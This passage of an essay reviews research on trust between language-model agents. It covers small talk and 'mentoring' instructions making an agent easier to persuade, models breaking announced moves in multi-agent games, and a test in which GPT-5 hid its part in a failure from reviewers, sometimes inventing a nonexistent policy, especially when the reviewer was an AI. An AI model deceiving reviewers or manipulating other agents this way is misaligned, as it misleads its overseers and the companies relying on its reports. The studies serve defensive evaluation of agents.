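If a company's agent is itself a language model, asking the agent how much it trusts the adviser could produce a misleading answer, as Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) show in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*.

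In each experiment, one copy of a model, corresponding to the adviser, tried to win the trust of another copy, corresponding to the agent. The researchers built trust in three ways: the adviser made small talk with the agent for three turns, the agent received a prewritten friendly conversation of the same length, or the agent's standing instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. They also combined those instructions with small talk.

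They then measured trust in three ways:

- A questionnaire of 18 questions, adapted from one that psychologists use for couples, asked the agent how dependable and predictable the adviser was and how much faith it had in it.
- Versions of the investment game asked the agent how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 it would entrust to the adviser.
- In a persuasion test, the adviser sent one message arguing against the agent's usual answer, and the researchers recorded whether the answer changed. The test used 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between pairs of politicians.

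The persuasion test is the best designed of the three. The agent always saw the same argument for a given question, so any difference between the methods must come from the relationship rather than the quality of the argument.

The table shows Buyl and colleagues' results, averaged over the versions of each method and over the three models they tested. The figures are changes in percentage points relative to the same models without trust-building.

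| How the researchers built trust | Stated faith in the adviser | Share of $10 invested | Share of $100,000 invested | Answers changed on disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | +10.5 | +7.0 | −1.4 | +17.1 |
| Prewritten conversation | +8.8 | +9.0 | −2.6 | +13.0 |
| Standing instructions | +3.3 | +11.1 | +7.8 | +11.9 |
| Standing instructions and small talk | +10.0 | +8.3 | −5.3 | +21.0 |

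Standing instructions alone produced the largest increase in investment but the smallest increase in the agent's stated faith in the adviser. Adding small talk tripled the gain in stated faith and made the agent easier to persuade, but it also made the agent less willing to invest large sums. The company therefore couldn't use an agent's stated faith to predict whether the agent was about to hand over $100,000.

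The models also differed. DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers hardly changed with any method, yet small talk was especially effective at making it change its mind. A company that relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that this model was immune to these methods.

Buyl and colleagues report correlations between different kinds of measure that range from small to strongly negative. The strongest, between stated faith and the share of $1,000 invested, was −0.54. But the correlations compare only 24 versions of the trust-building methods, so a correlation has to be larger than about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Only two of the 21 are significant. The results are therefore better evidence that stated trust fails to predict behaviour than that it predicts the opposite.

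### Why small talk shouldn't work

Being friendly is just as easy for a disloyal adviser as for a loyal one, so by Bayes' rule three turns of small talk should not change the agent's belief about whether its adviser is loyal.

The experiments suggest that the adviser needs to make little effort to change answers. Buyl and colleagues wrote eight versions of its instructions, with advice such as using humour, offering compliments or showing empathy. One version gave no advice about building rapport. With that version, the share of answers changed on the disputed questions was 17.4 percentage points higher than with no trust-building, about the same increase as with the other versions.

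The content of the agent's instructions mattered more. Telling the agent only that it was talking to another AI system raised the share of changed answers by 1.2 points, while telling it that it had a mentoring relationship with the adviser raised it by 20 points. Adding small talk to the mentoring instructions increased the effect to 25.4 points. A company that describes the adviser as a trusted partner in its agent's instructions, perhaps to encourage cooperation, may make the agent easier to mislead.

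Buyl and colleagues suggest that the models' stated trust may come largely from social cues and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This could also explain some of the persuasion. After a pleasant conversation, a model may go along with its partner without judging whether the partner is reliable, and the result for the company is the same as if the model had trusted the partner.

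The models in these experiments were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which their developers have since replaced several times, so the sizes of the effects are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers paired each model only with a copy of itself, and every conversation was short. An adviser from another company might be more or less persuasive, and an agent with a memory could judge the adviser by its past results.

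### Announcements and actions

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in games where players could see what the others had done. Groups of five language models played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every player privately planned its move, announced a move to the others and then chose one, which didn't have to match its plan or announcement. After seeing everyone's moves, each player rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5. The next round's instructions repeated its ratings.

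The players were equals, and their announcements were about their own intentions. This makes the setting simpler than one where the advice is about suppliers and the agent can't easily check it against the facts.

The table shows the share of announcements that players broke when all five used the same model, with their average trust in one another in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
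|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (1.2) | 27% (2.6) | 98% (1.1) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (2.8) | 37% (3.5) | 99% (1.1) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (2.2) | 54% (2.3) | 10% (4.3) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (2.2) | 62% (1.7) | 66% (1.7) |
| Public goods | 26% (2.1) | 20% (3.2) | 88% (1.6) |
| Weakest link | 15% (3.7) | 0% (5.0) | 25% (3.7) |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it had announced in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes and nobody gains by misleading the others. It went against most of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, where each player would prefer that someone else make a sacrifice. A company therefore can't assume that an adviser that was honest in one kind of task will be honest in another without comparing the incentives.

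When players broke their word, they had often written in their private plans that they would. In the groups with the highest rates, this was true of more than 90 percent of broken announcements. But the models wrote these plans on request, and the plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

Players' trust ratings were lower where broken announcements were more common, with a correlation of about −0.87 across the 18 combinations in the table. Unlike the agents won over by small talk, these players had a track record to judge by, and their ratings broadly matched it.

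### Honest announcements that help nobody

Someone can consistently do what they announce and still not be trustworthy, as the diner's dilemma shows. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives the diner $10 of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5. Each diner gains $3 (5 − 2) if all five order the cheap dish, but only $2 (10 − 8) if all order the expensive one. Yet a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra $6, so each does better by switching whatever the others do.

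The five Llama players announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one. They did each other no harm and earned an average of 2.99, almost the best shared outcome, yet gave each other an average trust rating of 1.1. The five GPT-5.2 players announced that they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. They earned 2.00, and their trust in each other was almost as low.

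Shi and colleagues also describe groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. Trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, but every player still earned 2.00. The paper's detailed figures show this change most clearly in groups with a Claude majority, while many announcements remained false in groups with a GPT-5.2 majority.

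Honesty can also come with cooperation. In the public-goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. If nobody contributes, each ends up with 5, and if everyone contributes everything, each gets 7.5. Both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than a tenth in the last. The Claude players also became more cooperative, and their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. The GPT-5.2 players mostly became honest about not contributing, and their average payoff slipped from 5.12 to 5.03.

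The company needs to know whether an adviser's recommendations serve the company's interests. If it measures only whether advisers do what they announce, it will give a high rating to an adviser that openly overcharges.

### Who exploits whom

Mixing models in a group led to large differences in payoffs. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama player that announced first earned an average of 0.82 when grouped with four GPT-5.2 players, while the others earned 2.37. With four Claude players, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. A single Claude player grouped with four Llama players earned 5.99, about 4 more than each of them.

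Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models treat announcements. Llama's choices suggest that it takes the others' announcements as commitments and cooperates when they promise to, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat announcements as cheap talk. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

This explanation fits the GPT-5.2 groups well, since GPT-5.2 players broke 79 percent of their announcements, but it fits the Claude groups less well. The Claude players' deception rate was only 14 percent, yet the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time. Much of its loss must have come after its partners truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Llama's trust in the Claude players rose from about 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the later ones, even though it was subsidising their meals.

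The pattern also depends on the game and the make-up of the group. In the paper's detailed results, when two Llama players joined three GPT-5.2 players, the Llama players earned more (4.38 against 1.53). The exploitation was clearest in the diner's dilemma because splitting a bill moves money directly from people who order cheap meals to people who order expensive ones.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own outcome, as Arghal and colleagues did in the Confidence Game, so the results don't show how often the models would mislead a partner without that instruction. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. The mixed-group results still give the purchasing company a reason to test its agent against the adviser it will face, since an agent that does well with copies of itself may do badly with another model.

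### Deceiving software more than people

An adviser may also behave differently with a person than with a program. In a small informal test, GPT-5 played an AI team leader that had wrongly dismissed a warning before a failure at its company. It could admit this to a reviewer or hide its part in the failure. According to the instructions, the reviewer would accept its report without checking.

GPT-5 deceived a human reviewer in 56 percent of runs and an AI reviewer in 94 percent. The rate with an AI reviewer fell to 58 percent (29 of 50 runs) when a human director had requested the review but took no part in it, and was 90 percent when the director was an AI. GPT-5 apparently responded more to whether a human was involved at all than to who would read the report. It deceived human reviewers only by omission, while about half of its deceptions of AI reviewers included fabrications, such as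 a nonexistent policy.

If other models behave this way, a company that replaces its human buyer with a software agent could get less honest advice than the buyer did. An easy precaution would be to tell the adviser that people will bear the consequences.

But the evidence is limited to one model and two scenarios, and in both scenarios the model was protecting its own position. Another model classified most of the transcripts. Newer models recognised the scenarios as tests too often to give useful results, and an older model lied to both kinds of reviewer so often that the experiment could not show a difference between them.

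### Accuracy, rapport and words

Trust depended on different things in these experiments, partly because the people and models had different information. The trivia players saw the right answer after every round, and their reliance on the assistant slowly adjusted to its accuracy. The players in Shi and colleagues' games could compare announcements with actions, and their trust depended on how well the two matched. The models in Buyl and colleagues' experiments never learned whether the adviser was any good, and rapport affected their trust. The book buyers hadn't yet read the book, and persuasive language influenced their choices.

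Rapport and persuasion plausibly matter most when there is no evidence of the adviser's performance, but none of these studies tests that directly. A better experiment would give an agent a friendly adviser with a poor record and an unfriendly one with a good record, then vary how quickly the agent learns the results of their advice. Purchasing is one of the more dangerous settings because its results take so long to arrive.

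GPT-4o mini made better choices when it could read the trivia players' discussion, so relying only on an adviser's record would go too far. The company wants its agent to be influenced by an adviser's reasons but not by its friendliness. It can try to separate the two by having one program talk to the adviser and pass only the recommendation, the supporting facts and the adviser's past results to a second program, which makes the decision. A persuasive but false argument could still get through, so the agent would need to check important facts elsewhere.

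When the company tests copies of its agent on bad advice, it can have the adviser make a few turns of small talk with some of them first, then compare how many recommendations each group accepts. This measures the effect of rapport without relying on how much the agent says it trusts the adviser. If the adviser sells more turbines after small talk, the agent isn't ready to deal with that adviser alone.
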